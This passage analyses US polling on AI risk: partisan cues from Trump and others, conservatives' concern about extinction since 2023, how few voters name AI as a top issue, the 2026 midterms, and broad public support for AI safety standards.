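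Other evidence suggests that many Republicans haven't followed Trump on this subject. In the survey of likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. While 73% put safety ahead of innovation themselves, 42% thought he put innovation first, so at least 15% must have put safety first and thought he didn't.

A randomised experiment would test the theory best. Researchers could tell some people that Trump dismisses the danger, tell others that his former strategist Steve Bannon has called for a ban on superintelligence, and tell the rest nothing. If conservatives' worry fell after the first message and rose after the second, that would show that party cues can change it. To find out whether cues caused the change since 2023, pollsters would need to have interviewed the same people every few months. If cues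 were the cause, worry should have changed soon after politicians spoke, and most among people who follow politics closely. Repeated interviews would also show whether individuals had changed their minds or whether worried people had started calling themselves liberals.

Trump and Sacks have both attacked the warnings, but in polls conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023. Most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. If the accusations from the right have made anyone less afraid, something else has offset the effect.

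### Concern, priorities and votes

People who tell pollsters that AI may kill everyone don't necessarily think about it much. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities found that same month that, in their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

Jain reports a similar contrast from the survey of 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, about 2% thought it likely and did name AI. That means roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but thinking extinction likely seems to have had hardly any effect on whether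 people gave AI priority.

The title of Jain's piece goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". A top-two list leaves out whatever comes third, and people struggling with rent have good reason to put something else first. They may also think they can't do anything about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, mentioned *The Terminator* and then said "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Kim Witte's model of fear appeals predicts that people who feel unable to control a threat will often avoid thinking about it.

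Some writers nevertheless expected AI to matter in the midterm elections of November 2026. Four days before the vote, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. But an opinion can guide a vote only if the voter thinks one party would handle the subject better. Ortutay and Sanders found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, which leaves only about four in ten with any reason to prefer one party because of it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March found the same lack of confidence in both parties.

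Legislators who want to regulate AI have public support. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans thought AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% disagreed. This support does not depend on fear of extinction. In Engagious' first round of research, participants backed six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. But only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, so legislators who do nothing about it have little reason to expect voters to punish them.
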